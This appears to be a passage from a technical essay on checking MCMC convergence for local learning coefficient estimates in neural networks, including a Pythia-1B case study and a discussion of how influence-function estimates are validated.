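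Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) partly agreed in *Connecting the Dots*, which reports experiments with networks of up to seven layers. They agreed that the classical R-hat is unsuitable for weights because it assumes that each parameter has one identifiable meaning. Averaging R-hat over all weights makes it even less reliable. Chains move more in the middle layers, which increases the within-chain variance and lowers R-hat, so the average can suggest that the whole network has converged when the first layer hasn't.

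But they also found substantial disagreement between the predictions of different chains in a model whose stated uncertainty was accurate. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also finds several distinct groups of predictions. Symmetries can't explain these groups, because symmetric settings of the weights give the same predictions. A researcher therefore can't dismiss every disagreement between weights as harmless relabelling. Sommer and colleagues proposed judging each chain separately, by calculating R-hat across four parts of the chain and plotting its running predictive score. This suits studies in which the chains are meant to find different solutions. In an LLC study the chains are meant to measure the same valley, so disagreement between them remains a warning.

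Later practice is mixed. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) still checks the weights, and reports R-hat values between 1.0 and 1.1 for 95–99% of them. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found reasonably good diagnostics for outputs and weaker ones for weights. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics did not appreciably change the predictions, which is direct evidence for checking only the number that will be reported.

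*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) applies that approach strictly. It compares four chains on two numbers, the estimated noise level and the test error. For one sampler on the larger network, R-hat was at most 1.04 and every chain reached the same values. But the ESS was only 70 to 170, and the paper does not claim full convergence.

### A trend that is clear and small

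For Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, a standard check on the scalar itself gave a bad result. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict numbers generated by hidden linear rules. Some models learned a general method and others memorized the rules in their training data. They used the LLC to compare the complexity of the two solutions in models with about 2.65 million parameters. Each estimate used eight chains, with 2,500 steps of burn-in and 1,500 recorded draws.

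According to the Geweke statistic, most chains were far from converged, with values well outside the range from −2 to 2. Carroll and colleagues judged the statistic too sensitive for their purpose, because the draws clustered so tightly that minute trends registered as large scores. They introduced the relative percentage difference (RPD):

RPD = (average of last 50% − average of first 10%) / overall average × 100%

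The RPD's numerator is Geweke's with the sign reversed, and its denominator is the size of the measured quantity instead of its standard error. The RPD was typically below 1% even where the Geweke score was large. Of 25 checkpoints, 16 were below 1% and 22 below 2%, and the exceptions were the ones whose traces looked less settled. Carroll and colleagues disregarded the extreme Geweke values. They also used R-hat across chains, and chose a step size from a range where it hardly affected the LLC estimate.

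An invented example shows how the two statistics can disagree. Suppose an LLC trace of 1,500 draws rises steadily from 50.0 to 50.6, with random fluctuations around the trend that have a standard deviation of 0.5. Four draws carry as much information as one independent draw, so S is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The first 10% averages 50.03 and the last half 50.45. The standard error of the difference is √(1/150 + 1/750) = 0.089, so Z is −4.7. The RPD is 0.8%. If the same rise took only 150 draws, Z would be −1.5 and the chain would pass the test on Z with the same RPD.

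The argument for the RPD is that the Geweke test, with enough draws, detects any drift, and a chain that starts at the bottom of a valley always has some. A researcher comparing models whose LLCs differ by 30% has no reason to discard a run over a drift of 0.8%. The RPD also distinguished better checkpoints from worse ones in this study, which shows that it can give a bad result.

The RPD makes no allowance for noise. In the ten-draw chain 1 above, it is −2.4%, although that chain shows no real evidence of a trend. The RPD also changes if a constant is subtracted from every loss. Suppose a model's trained loss is 3.000 and the excess loss rises from 0.050 to 0.055. The LLC estimate rises by 10%, but the RPD of the raw loss is 0.16%. The Geweke statistic is the same for raw and excess losses. Carroll and colleagues refer only to the "trajectory", so it is unclear which of the two they used.

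A large Geweke score can also come from a poor estimate of S. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) notes that the statistic is very sensitive to the settings used to estimate S. If a program ignored the correlation between draws in the 1,500-draw example, S would be a quarter of its correct value and Z would be double its correct value. In that case, it would be better to correct S than to drop the test.

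The size of an acceptable drift depends on the comparison, too. The traces that had not settled came from the final checkpoints of models trained on few rules, and Carroll and colleagues used such checkpoints to measure the memorizing solution. An LLC chain normally climbs from w₀, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. This would exaggerate their finding that the LLC of the memorizing solution rises with the number of rules. A drift of a few per cent would matter little if that rise is large, but the general 1% or 2% figure cannot settle this. (That they adopted the RPD after seeing the Geweke scores is a separate concern.)

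Reporting the drift with a confidence interval would answer both sides. In the 1,500-draw example, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.2%, so the drift is real and almost certainly below 2%. In the ten-draw chain, it runs from about −10% to 5%, so the chain is too short to establish either point.

### What a steady average can hide

Chains can agree because they are all stuck in the same place. R-hat relies on chains starting far apart, but LLC chains all start at w₀. Sommer and colleagues describe "dying samplers" that freeze almost immediately near their starting point, and their traces would be stable.

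The problem of unvisited regions, which Brown's proof revealed, can be severe. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler that reproduced one of eight clusters exactly and ignored the rest. It missed 87% of the target but had an ESS of 0.99 out of a possible 1. ESS here measures how evenly the draws would have to be reweighted to match the target, not how correlated they are. Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out further unseen regions.

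Slow drift is harder to see than a stuck chain because each stretch of the trace looks level. A rise of 0.8% over 1,500 draws would become 8% over 15,000 if it continued at the same rate. Neither the Geweke diagnostic nor the RPD predicts whether the rise will continue. The only direct test is to run at least one set of chains several times longer.

None of these statistics can detect a bias that every chain shares. With step size h = 0.4 in the earlier bell-curve example, every uncorrected chain gives an average excess loss 11% too high. The chains agree with each other, and running them longer only narrows the error bar around the wrong value. A second run at h = 0.2 would expose the problem, because it reduces the error to 5% and so moves the estimate by roughly as much as the error that remains.

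Noise from small batches can make the diagnostics look misleadingly good. Carroll and colleagues reused the batch losses from the sampling steps as their recorded values, as is usual. Suppose this added independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each value in the two ten-draw chains. The noise would be much larger than the original variation within each chain, and R-hat would drop from 1.48 to about 1.01 on average. The correlation between neighbouring draws would nearly disappear, which would raise the ESS. The standard error would still grow, which gives some protection against being misled. Evaluating every recorded draw on the same fixed set of examples removes the problem.

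A check on an average does not show that a covariance calculated from the same draws is accurate. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), Timaeus's software for LLC estimation, also calculates influence estimates from covariances between the losses on different examples. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also needs a covariance, but it checks its sampling mainly by whether the loss trace rises and levels off, which is a check on the mean. If the standard deviation of the loss is a tenth of its mean, an ESS of 400 determines the mean to within 0.5%. For two normally distributed losses with a correlation of 0.1, the same ESS gives a standard error of about 50% of their covariance. Reducing this to 10% would take an ESS of about 10,000.

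### A reduced check with something behind it

Physicists working on lattice field theory simulate a field on a grid of points, and they have the same difficulty with global checks as neural-network researchers. *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (Iso and Wang, 2026) studies trained samplers whose overall match to the target gets rapidly worse as the grid grows, because tiny errors at many points add up, much as they do in the acceptance rate of a large model.

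They first compared two samplers on a problem with an exact solution. Both had a similarly poor global ESS (of the reweighting kind). One gave a 32% error in the susceptibility, a measure of how strongly the field as a whole fluctuates. The other gave no error in it, because its errors affected only fine detail. The quantity of interest could therefore be accurate or inaccurate at a similar global ESS. On a harder problem with a 64 × 64 grid, the ESS was below a thousandth of the number of draws, yet the samplers reproduced averages of the magnetization, the field's overall level, to within a few per cent.

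Iso and Wang then built an accept-or-reject test that compares only the magnetization with its target distribution. It accepted about 80% of proposals. Because the test corrects errors only in the magnetization, they followed it with local HMC updates, which preserve the exact target distribution. About ten rounds removed most of the fine-scale error at every grid size they studied. Some bias remained, mostly in large-scale patterns that the test did not cover and that local updates correct slowly.

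This reduced check is credible because exact updates repair what the test ignores and because the correct distribution of the tested quantity is known independently. Iso and Wang obtained that distribution for the larger grids from separate simulations at fixed magnetization. Estimating it from the samplers' own weights was reliable only on the smallest grid. An ordinary SGLD study of a large model has neither exact updates nor an independently known distribution. It can rely on Iso and Wang's conclusion that a poor global match need not make an average inaccurate, but it cannot use their correction to reduce the error.

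### Running the check

The researcher should first write down the smallest difference in the reported number that they will treat as meaningful. If that is a 5% difference between two checkpoints, sampling error and drift together should be well below 5%, perhaps 1%.

Four chains are a sensible minimum, and eight make a single odd chain easier to recognize. At least some should start from w₀ plus enough random noise that their loss begins above the expected level. Their loss should then fall to the same level that the loss of chains started at w₀ rises to. This restores some of the diversity in starting points that R-hat relies on, although a large displacement can push a chain into a different valley.

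Three plots reveal most problems. The first shows each chain's excess loss from the first step, including burn-in, with a line at zero. The second shows each chain's running LLC estimate. The third shows each chain's distance from w₀, which is easy to record because it is one number per draw, and which can reveal movement that does not show up in the loss. A study that reports a covariance should also plot the running covariance in each chain.

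Vehtari and colleagues' thresholds, an R-hat below 1.01 and a total ESS above 400, are reasonable defaults. An ESS of 400 makes the standard error a twentieth of the draws' standard deviation, which may or may not be small enough for the study. The introductory example for *DevInterp* uses four chains of 200 draws, so it would reach 400 only if every two draws carried as much information as one independent draw. Roy describes a rule that stops sampling when the confidence interval around the average is narrower than a preset tolerance, and the researcher can apply the same tolerance to the interval for the drift. The researcher can then test for shared bias by repeating the run once with half the step size and twice as many steps.

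If a run fails, the researcher should extend the same chains and keep the original record, as Ji and colleagues did in their Pythia-1B study, instead of drawing new chains until a set passes. The plots usually suggest what went wrong:

| What the plots show | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss stays near zero and the distance hardly grows | Steps too short, or a stuck chain | Lengthen the steps and try displaced starts |
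| All chains are still rising at the end | Burn-in too short | Extend the chains and discard more of the beginning |
| Each chain is level, but at a different height | Slow mixing, or separate regions | Extend the chains, and do not report a pooled average if the gap persists |
| Loss shoots upwards or becomes infinite | Steps too long | Shorten the steps and rerun every model in the comparison |
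| Loss settles below zero excess | w₀ is not at the bottom of its valley | Train further or hold the chain closer to w₀ |
| Everything agrees, but halving the step moves the average | Bias shared by all chains | Keep shortening the steps until the average stops moving |
| Loss is level while the distance keeps growing | Flat directions still unexplored | Run longer, or limit the claim to the region reached |

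## A billion-parameter test case: shrinking the target until formal checks work again

When a sampler fails its checks, a researcher can run it longer, shorten its steps, or change its target distribution. Ji and colleagues changed the target in their November 2026 study of Pythia-1B. They sampled one component of the network at a time, on a fixed set of examples, and stayed close enough to the trained weights to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged. R-hat and effective sample size (ESS) were then good for every component. But under these conditions, a curvature calculation that needs no chains gives almost the same ranking.

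### A mechanism to compare against

The researchers examine whether the components that matter most to a behaviour are also the ones whose parameters the data constrain most tightly. The behaviour is choosing the right closing bracket in a nested string. A simple program can do this by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the researchers know the correct value of every intermediate quantity.

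Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The nine components in each layer are eight attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP, which processes each position separately. Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of the model's 144 components to a bracket circuit using only interventions. Choosing the circuit partly by its geometry would have guaranteed some agreement between geometry and circuit membership. In one test, they removed the directions that encode the stack from the components that write it, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random directions left accuracy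 between 58.4% and 62.6%. They then measured geometry and intervention effects at all 154 published checkpoints.

They also limited how far a sampled model may stray from the original. Its predictions must stay within 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the original's in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Its loss may change by at most 0.1 nats and its accuracy by at most two percentage points, and no block of weights may move by more than half its typical weight size. The prediction limits must also hold at a half and a quarter of the displacement. The exact thresholds are a convention, but they make it possible to check whether a chain has stayed near the trained model.

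### Where the SGLD chains ended

Ji and colleagues first ran SGLD with the settings of the reference implementation, Timaeus's *DevInterp*. They sampled five single components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each of the 24 conditions. They also tried a much weaker and a much stronger pull towards the trained weights. The weaker one came from their earlier sweep of the whole network. In the table, ε is the step size, γ the strength of the pull and nβ the weight on the loss. The last column gives the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint, which was 1.38 before sampling.

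| Settings | Median weight movement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside the region | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 100, nβ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 100, nβ = 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| ε = 10⁻⁴, γ = 100, nβ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| ε = 10⁻⁴, γ = 100, nβ = 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| Weak pull (γ up to 0.1), nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
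| Strong pull (γ = 10⁶), ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

No chain with the reference settings ended inside the region. The LLC estimate, which can't be negative if the sampler is working around a true minimum, was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. At the smaller step size, its median was −172 with nβ at 636 and −544 with nβ at 1,700. At the larger step size, the chains for the full model and the MLPs diverged. Five of the six targets were single components, so sampling fewer parameters was not enough to prevent these failures.

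The size of the noise explains the distance. Over 160 updates, after allowing for the pull, the noise alone moves a weight by about 0.038 at the smaller step size and 0.089 at the larger one. This is a 2.3-fold increase, which matches the increase in movement in the table. Raising nβ, which strengthens the gradient, did not change the movement.

With ε at 10⁻⁵ and nβ at 1,700, the gradient part of a typical update was only 0.14% as long as the noise, but it still produced the negative estimates by fine-tuning the model on brackets as the chain wandered. The noise spreads over every direction, whereas the gradient keeps pushing along the few that lower the loss. An attention head has about 2.1 million parameters, so the noise along any one direction is about 1/1,450 of its total length. A gradient step of 0.14% is therefore about twice as long as the noise in the gradient's direction.

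Pythia-1B was trained on general text, and its weights are not at a minimum of the bracket loss, so fine-tuning could still lower that loss. Ji and colleagues work out the effect of starting away from a minimum for a single parameter with a parabolic loss. If the curvature is 1, nβ is 636 and γ is 100, the estimate becomes negative when the chain starts more than 0.037 from the true minimum.

A stronger pull can hold the weights to within about 5% of their typical size, but this takes a γ of roughly 700,000, which makes the gradient negligible. The spread of the weights then reflects only what the researcher chose, so the 48 chains in the bottom row would have stayed inside the region whatever the data were.

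### Sampling one component with a full Metropolis test

The replacement procedure varies the parameters of only one component, which has between 2.1 million and 34 million, and holds the rest of the network fixed. It replaces the bracket loss with K, the average KL divergence from the trained model's predictions, so the trained weights are an exact minimum and the estimate cannot be negative. It evaluates every proposal on the same 128 strings, which removes batch noise, and accepts or rejects each one with the Metropolis rule.

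The proposal is

u′ = √(1 − a²) u + a r z

where u is the current displacement from the trained weights in units of their typical size, and z is fresh standard normal noise. The prior, a bell curve of width r, does the work of the pull in SGLD. Ji and colleagues set r to 0.1 and a to 0.9. If u follows the prior, so does u′. The prior and the proposal densities therefore cancel in the Metropolis ratio, and the chance of acceptance is

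min(1, exp(−nβ [K(u′) − K(u)]))

Unlike a MALA proposal, this one makes no numerical error with respect to the prior, so only the change in K can cause a rejection. If K varies little between draws, the sampler accepts most proposals even with 34 million parameters. It needs only a forward pass over the strings, not gradients.

The researchers ran four chains per target, each with 256 burn-in steps and 512 recorded draws, which took about 3,000 passes over the strings per target. Each chain started from its own random draw from the prior, which provided the varied starting points that R-hat needs and LLC chains usually lack. The researchers chose the settings using small pilot runs on two components, before comparing any estimate with the circuit.

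They sampled all 144 components of the final checkpoint on synthetic bracket strings and again on brackets in natural text. All 288 targets passed, with R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS of at least 400 for the mean, the centre and the tails of the distribution. The protocol allowed longer runs of the same chains where 512 draws fell short. For 18 components, they also lowered a to 0.5, which changes the chain's path but not its target. All 36 estimates stayed within three standard errors of the originals.

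### Why passing was easy

With these settings, K hardly varies over the prior, so the posterior is almost the same distribution and the sampler should reject few proposals. If it accepted every proposal in a parabolic valley, successive values of K would have a correlation of 1 − a² = 0.19, and the 2,048 draws would be equivalent to about 1,390 independent ones, well above the ESS threshold of 400.

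What the chains measured in this regime is curvature. For a parabolic valley the estimate has an exact formula:

λ̂ = ½ × sum over directions of [nβ r² μ / (1 + nβ r² μ)]

where μ is the curvature in each direction. If nβ r² μ is large, a direction contributes one half, and the sum counts constrained directions, as an LLC should. If it is small, the direction contributes in proportion to its curvature, and the sum is just the total curvature multiplied by a constant. This total is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, and Ji and colleagues also estimated it directly, without chains. Across components, its rank correlation with the sampled estimates was 0.997 on the synthetic strings and 0.999 on natural text.

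Changing the settings confirms this reading. Doubling nβ roughly doubled the estimates, and halving r cut them to a quarter. An LLC is an exponent that is a property of the valley, so it shouldn't depend on either setting. The 288 passes therefore show that the estimates accurately measure total curvature, although they are labeled as LLC estimates.

The more interesting regime has a high inverse temperature, nβ, which controls how strongly the draws concentrate at low loss. The researchers tried to reach it with a gradient-guided Metropolis sampler. They took seven components at six checkpoints, with three values of r and values of nβ from 100 to a million, and sampled both the true K and its parabolic approximation. Of these 630 matched pairs, 405 passed the formal checks for both targets on K itself (the "energy"), and 329 passed on every quantity recorded. Failures were concentrated at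 nβ of 100,000 and above, where the steepest directions forced short steps and the chains therefore mixed slowly in the other directions. Other failures came from MLPs at the largest r, where the draws left the region. So the chains passed where the prior dominated and tended to fail where the estimate would have started to reflect the number of directions. Ji and colleagues call the high-temperature regime "indicated rather than resolved", which fits these results if "high temperature" means high inverse temperature.

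They covered that regime by estimating the spread of curvatures for every component at every checkpoint and using it in the formula above. To check the result, they drew directly from the parabolic approximation to the posterior, without a Markov chain, for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. The two calculations agreed to within about 2% in the median, and every draw stayed inside the region. At nβ r² = 10,000, departures from the parabola made up 0.032% of the typical estimate. This agreement is better evidence than a passed R-hat, because it compares two independent calculations of the same number. The count also never leveled off, growing about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ r² up to a million, so there is no single value to report as the component's LLC.

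Measuring components separately has another drawback, which is that their estimates do not add up to the estimate for the whole network. If the loss is (u + v)², each parameter alone has an LLC of one half, but so does the pair, because changes in u and v can cancel. In Pythia-1B, the eight attention heads of the first layer had a joint estimate of 3.90, while their separate estimates added up to 4.14. The difference was small, but it was 5.7 times a cautious bound on its standard error.

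### What the passed checks left open

On the synthetic strings, the sampled estimates ranked the 144 components in a similar order to the measured effects of setting each component's output to zero, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. Every chain passed the diagnostics in both cases, so they did not reveal this difference.

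Ji and colleagues list this among their limitations and note that they never identified the circuit on natural text. The natural sample was also small, with 177 closing brackets compared with 5,493 in the synthetic sample. Shrinking the outputs by just 1% gave a correlation of 0.19, so very strong interventions were not the cause.

The results depended heavily on the choice of units. In a control run, the researchers gave every weight the same absolute spread of 0.001 instead of a spread proportional to its typical size, which also changed the overall scale of the perturbations. The correlation with interventions rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. All 288 targets passed again. R-hat can confirm that four chains sampled the same distribution, but it can't determine which of two distributions a study should sample, and here that choice changed the scientific conclusion.

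Between adjacent training checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its intervention effect, after adjustment for overall loss, weight size and training step. As a control, the component's own intervention curve was replaced with the whole network's median curve. The correlation was still 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share. The study's other stated limitations are that it covers one model, one synthetic task, one main batch of inputs and one fixed choice of units. A second batch of strings, tested on 33 components, reproduced the curvature trajectories almost exactly.

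### A failed sampler with a plausible curve

The SGLD chains with the weak pull fail the locality test as badly as any others. At the final checkpoint, they left the full model with a loss of 10.56, close to the 10.83 it would get by guessing uniformly among the 50,304 entries in its vocabulary. Yet the output of the sweep that used these settings looks meaningful.

Ji and colleagues compared each component's SGLD curve over training with the development of a feature inside the model, the distance back to the most recent unmatched bracket. They tracked the feature by measuring how well a linear readout could recover it from the model's internal state. The median correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.15 for intervention effects and below 0.4 for curvature. Someone who had run only the SGLD sweep could easily have presented the 0.75 as validation.

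The correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.05. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate in their levels even if they are unrelated. A steady trend doesn't fully explain the correlation in levels, because removing it still left a correlation of 0.60, though a shared curved trend would survive that adjustment. None of the other measurements did better than 0.06 on changes, so the 0.05 doesn't count against SGLD in particular, and this test may be too noisy to detect a real link.

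The full model's estimates may have a simpler explanation. If sampling wrecks the network, it ends at roughly the same loss whichever checkpoint it started from. The estimate is nβ times the increase in loss, so it would then be higher for checkpoints with a lower original loss. Across the 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the original loss was 0.99. This does not explain the results for single components, whose correlation with the feature was still about 0.6 after controlling for the original loss, and 0.46 after also controlling for weight size.

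The sweep also shows that a ranking can stay stable when the estimates behind it change. Ji and colleagues had averaged over all 160 updates for each component, including the burn-in. Using only the last 60 gave estimates that were typically 1.9 times as large but barely changed the ranking of the components (correlation 0.994). The loss was still rising within those last 60 draws in 90.5% of the runs. A scalar-specific check on the ranking would have passed, although the chains had not converged and had left the region they were meant to describe. The researchers therefore call the output a "finite-horizon sampling response" and used other methods for their claims about local geometry.

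### Checks in other studies above a billion parameters

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight, with γ at 300, nβ at 30 and four chains. The chains had only 100 steps for models of a billion parameters or more, and one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor. They report no R-hat, ESS or acceptance rate, and their check is external to the sampler.

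Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to increasingly coarse grids until its loss rose by 0.5 nats, and recorded how many grid values the model needed to stay within that limit. In theory, a model with a higher LLC occupies a narrower valley and needs a finer grid. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the number of grid values rose linearly with the LLC estimate, with an R² of at least 0.98. A sampler that produced meaningless estimates would be unlikely to pass this test by chance, except that both quantities also rise with training, and the researchers note that plotting the number of grid values against the training step gives similar curves. The 0.98 is a correlation in levels, like the 0.75 above, and comparing changes between checkpoints would be a harder test. When they instead compressed the models by simplifying their weight matrices, the relationship was looser, and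 for the largest model it flattened late in training.

Ji and colleagues did not rerun these settings, so their displacement figures do not apply to them. The published estimates, which are in the hundreds, still indicate how far the chains moved. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' average loss is 3.3 nats above the trained model's. Limiting that increase to 0.1 nats, as in the Pythia-1B study, would cap the estimate at 3.

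A year before that study, Urdshals and colleagues had already described the problem and offered a partial defence. They call estimates in the hundreds unrealistic for networks with up to billions of parameters, and say that the results are sensitive to the inverse temperature. They also cite a proof that the inverse temperature controls the resolution, with a low value giving a coarse view of the landscape. For this reason they compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings and do not rely on the absolute values. A coarse view could well be useful, and the 0.5 nats they allow for rounding is coarse too. But a coarse view does not measure the immediate surroundings of the trained weights, and evidence about small perturbations can't validate it.

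*Patterning in Practice* tests its measurements by retraining the model. The model is a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot answers and tends to favour long, heavily formatted ones. Sampling took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack good theoretical control over how the samples relate to the intended posterior. They used covariances from the samples to reweight the training examples, then retrained the model with five random seeds. On questions where style pointed towards the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Reweighting by length alone did far worse.

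This result is not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the strength and direction of the reweighting by trying many options on the same benchmark. On a second benchmark, which they had also consulted, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A stronger test came from a 44.1-point drop in the reweighted model's score on one group of safety questions. The weights suggested that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. Resetting the weights of those pairs and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points. This prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that the covariances identified training examples that affect the model's behavior. It does not show that the chains sampled the intended posterior, though they may not have needed to for this purpose.

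## Checking influence estimates without retraining for every example

The reward-model researchers could retrain because they had only a few reweightings of the data to test. An influence study usually produces a score for every training example, and checking each score directly requires a separate training run. Researchers instead test many scores at once, or test them on data where they believe they already know the answer. We can see what these tests can miss most easily in a model small enough to retrain by hand.

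### The formula and a four-point example

Let J(θ) be the average loss on N training examples, L(z, θ) the loss on a single example z, and f(θ) the loss on a query, such as the painkiller answer. Give z a little extra weight ε in training. At the new minimum θ(ε), the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

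where H is the Hessian of J. The chain rule then gives the influence function:

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The right-hand gradient gives the direction the example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, and the left-hand gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L divided by N.

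Suppose a model predicts y as w times x, with half the squared error as its loss. The training points (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5). The best w is 2 and H is 2.5. The query is the point (1, 4), where the model's loss is 2.

| Point removed | Estimated change in w | Actual change in w | Estimated change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
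| (1, 3) | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| (2, 3) | +0.20 | +0.33 | −0.40 | −0.61 |
| (2, 5) | −0.20 | −0.33 | +0.40 | +0.72 |

The formula ranks the effects correctly but underestimates the largest by 45%. It uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a point with x = 2 takes away 40% of that curvature. The error nearly disappears in a larger dataset. With 100 copies of each point, removing one copy of (2, 5) raises the query loss by 0.00402, and the formula gives 0.00400.

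For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up 4 exabytes at four bytes each. Inverting H would take roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The best-known approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, the inputs and the gradient at the outputs. EK-FAC estimates the layer's curvature from separate statistics for each vector, then corrects its size in each direction. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, this replaces a table of 16 trillion entries with two of 4 million. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that fitting on more data cannot eliminate the error from this factorization.

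### Why leave-one-out retraining is a shaky reference

Retraining the regression always ends at the same w, but in a network, changing the random seed can affect the result more than removing one example does. Averaging out the seed's effect takes many training runs. Suppose a new seed typically shifts the query loss by 0.01 and removing a document shifts it by 0.0001. Measuring the document's effect to within half its size would then take about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it.

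Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, used a reference that takes less compute. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, once on each of 100 random subsets containing 70% of the training data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not, so the same 100 runs gave an estimate for every example. But when they split the runs in half and estimated the influence of training examples on test examples from each half, the two halves' estimates agreed poorly. A low correlation with such a reference is therefore weak evidence against an influence method.

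They also describe a problem that remains even without noise. If the training set contains several similar examples, removing one has almost no effect because the model can learn the same thing from the others. Leave-one-out retraining then correctly gives each one a score near zero, even though removing them all could change the model a lot.

### The quantity that influence functions approximate better

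Even a perfect leave-one-out reference would be the wrong one for testing whether the influence calculation is accurate. *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, an essay that draws on conversations with the influence-function researcher Roger Grosse, explains a 2022 result by Bae, Grosse and colleagues. They found that in neural networks, influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining badly and another quantity well. That quantity is the proximal Bregman response, the set of parameters that minimizes

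(average change in the model's outputs on the training data) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the trained model's parameters. The first term penalizes departures from the trained model's outputs, whether or not those outputs were correct. The second rewards a high loss on the example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θ₀. Computing the response takes a short optimization starting from the trained model instead of a new training run.

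In the regression with λ at zero, the response is identical to leave-one-out retraining if training has reached the minimum, but the two differ if training stops early. For example, if training on the dataset with 100 copies of each point stops at w = 1.5, the influence formula and the response both give a change in w of −0.0040 for one copy of (2, 5). Removing that copy and training to convergence would lower the final w by only 0.0020. Retraining without it from w = 0, with the same early stop, would lower the final w by about 0.0026.

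People disagree about whether the response is what users want to know. The essay argues that it "does not answer the often advertised question about leave-one-out", and that influence functions are good for forming hypotheses about data changes but not yet for predicting their effects. One commenter adds that learning an example and later unlearning it is very different from never having seen it. However, the essay acknowledges that the response looks related to the original question, takes far less compute and has few alternatives. It also describes a successful prediction, in which influence estimates suggested that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and separate experiments confirmed this. Another commenter points to evidence that EK-FAC scores correlate with the behaviour of models retrained on random halves of the data.

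The critics seem right about the use that matters most here. A developer who plans to delete documents and retrain needs to predict what retraining will do, and a close match to the proximal Bregman response doesn't show that the scores can do this. The match is more relevant to someone who wants to adjust a finished model to move it away from an example. The developer needs to know whether the scores predict the results of retraining at all, which researchers can test without retraining for each example.

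### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests many influence estimates at once. The researcher draws K random subsets D₁, …, D_K of the training set, often 100 of them, trains a model on each and records its loss on the query. Let τᵢ be the estimated change in query loss from including example i. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members:

gₖ = sum of τᵢ over the examples in Dₖ

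LDS = rank correlation between g₁, …, g_K and the K measured losses, averaged over queries

The regression uses six subsets of two points each. The table above gives the estimated change in query loss from removing each point, so the scores τ are those changes with their signs reversed.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Query loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 3) | +0.6 | 3.38 |
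| (1, 3) and (2, 3) | +0.2 | 2.42 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 3) | 0 | 2.00 |
| (2, 3) and (2, 5) | 0 | 2.00 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 5) | −0.2 | 1.62 |
| (1, 3) and (2, 5) | −0.6 | 0.98 |

The orders match, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though one of the four estimates was 45% too small. The LDS does not detect errors of scale, which is harmless for a study that reports a ranking but not for one that reports how much an answer would change.

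It is also a weak test of how a method handles redundant examples. If a document appears ten times, a random half of the data omits every copy about once in 1,024 draws, so 100 subsets have only a 9% chance of including such a case. A method that scored all ten copies at zero would do almost as well on the test, although deleting them together might remove the behaviour. Each prediction also adds up thousands of scores, so a method can do well on average while badly misjudging the one document a developer cares about.

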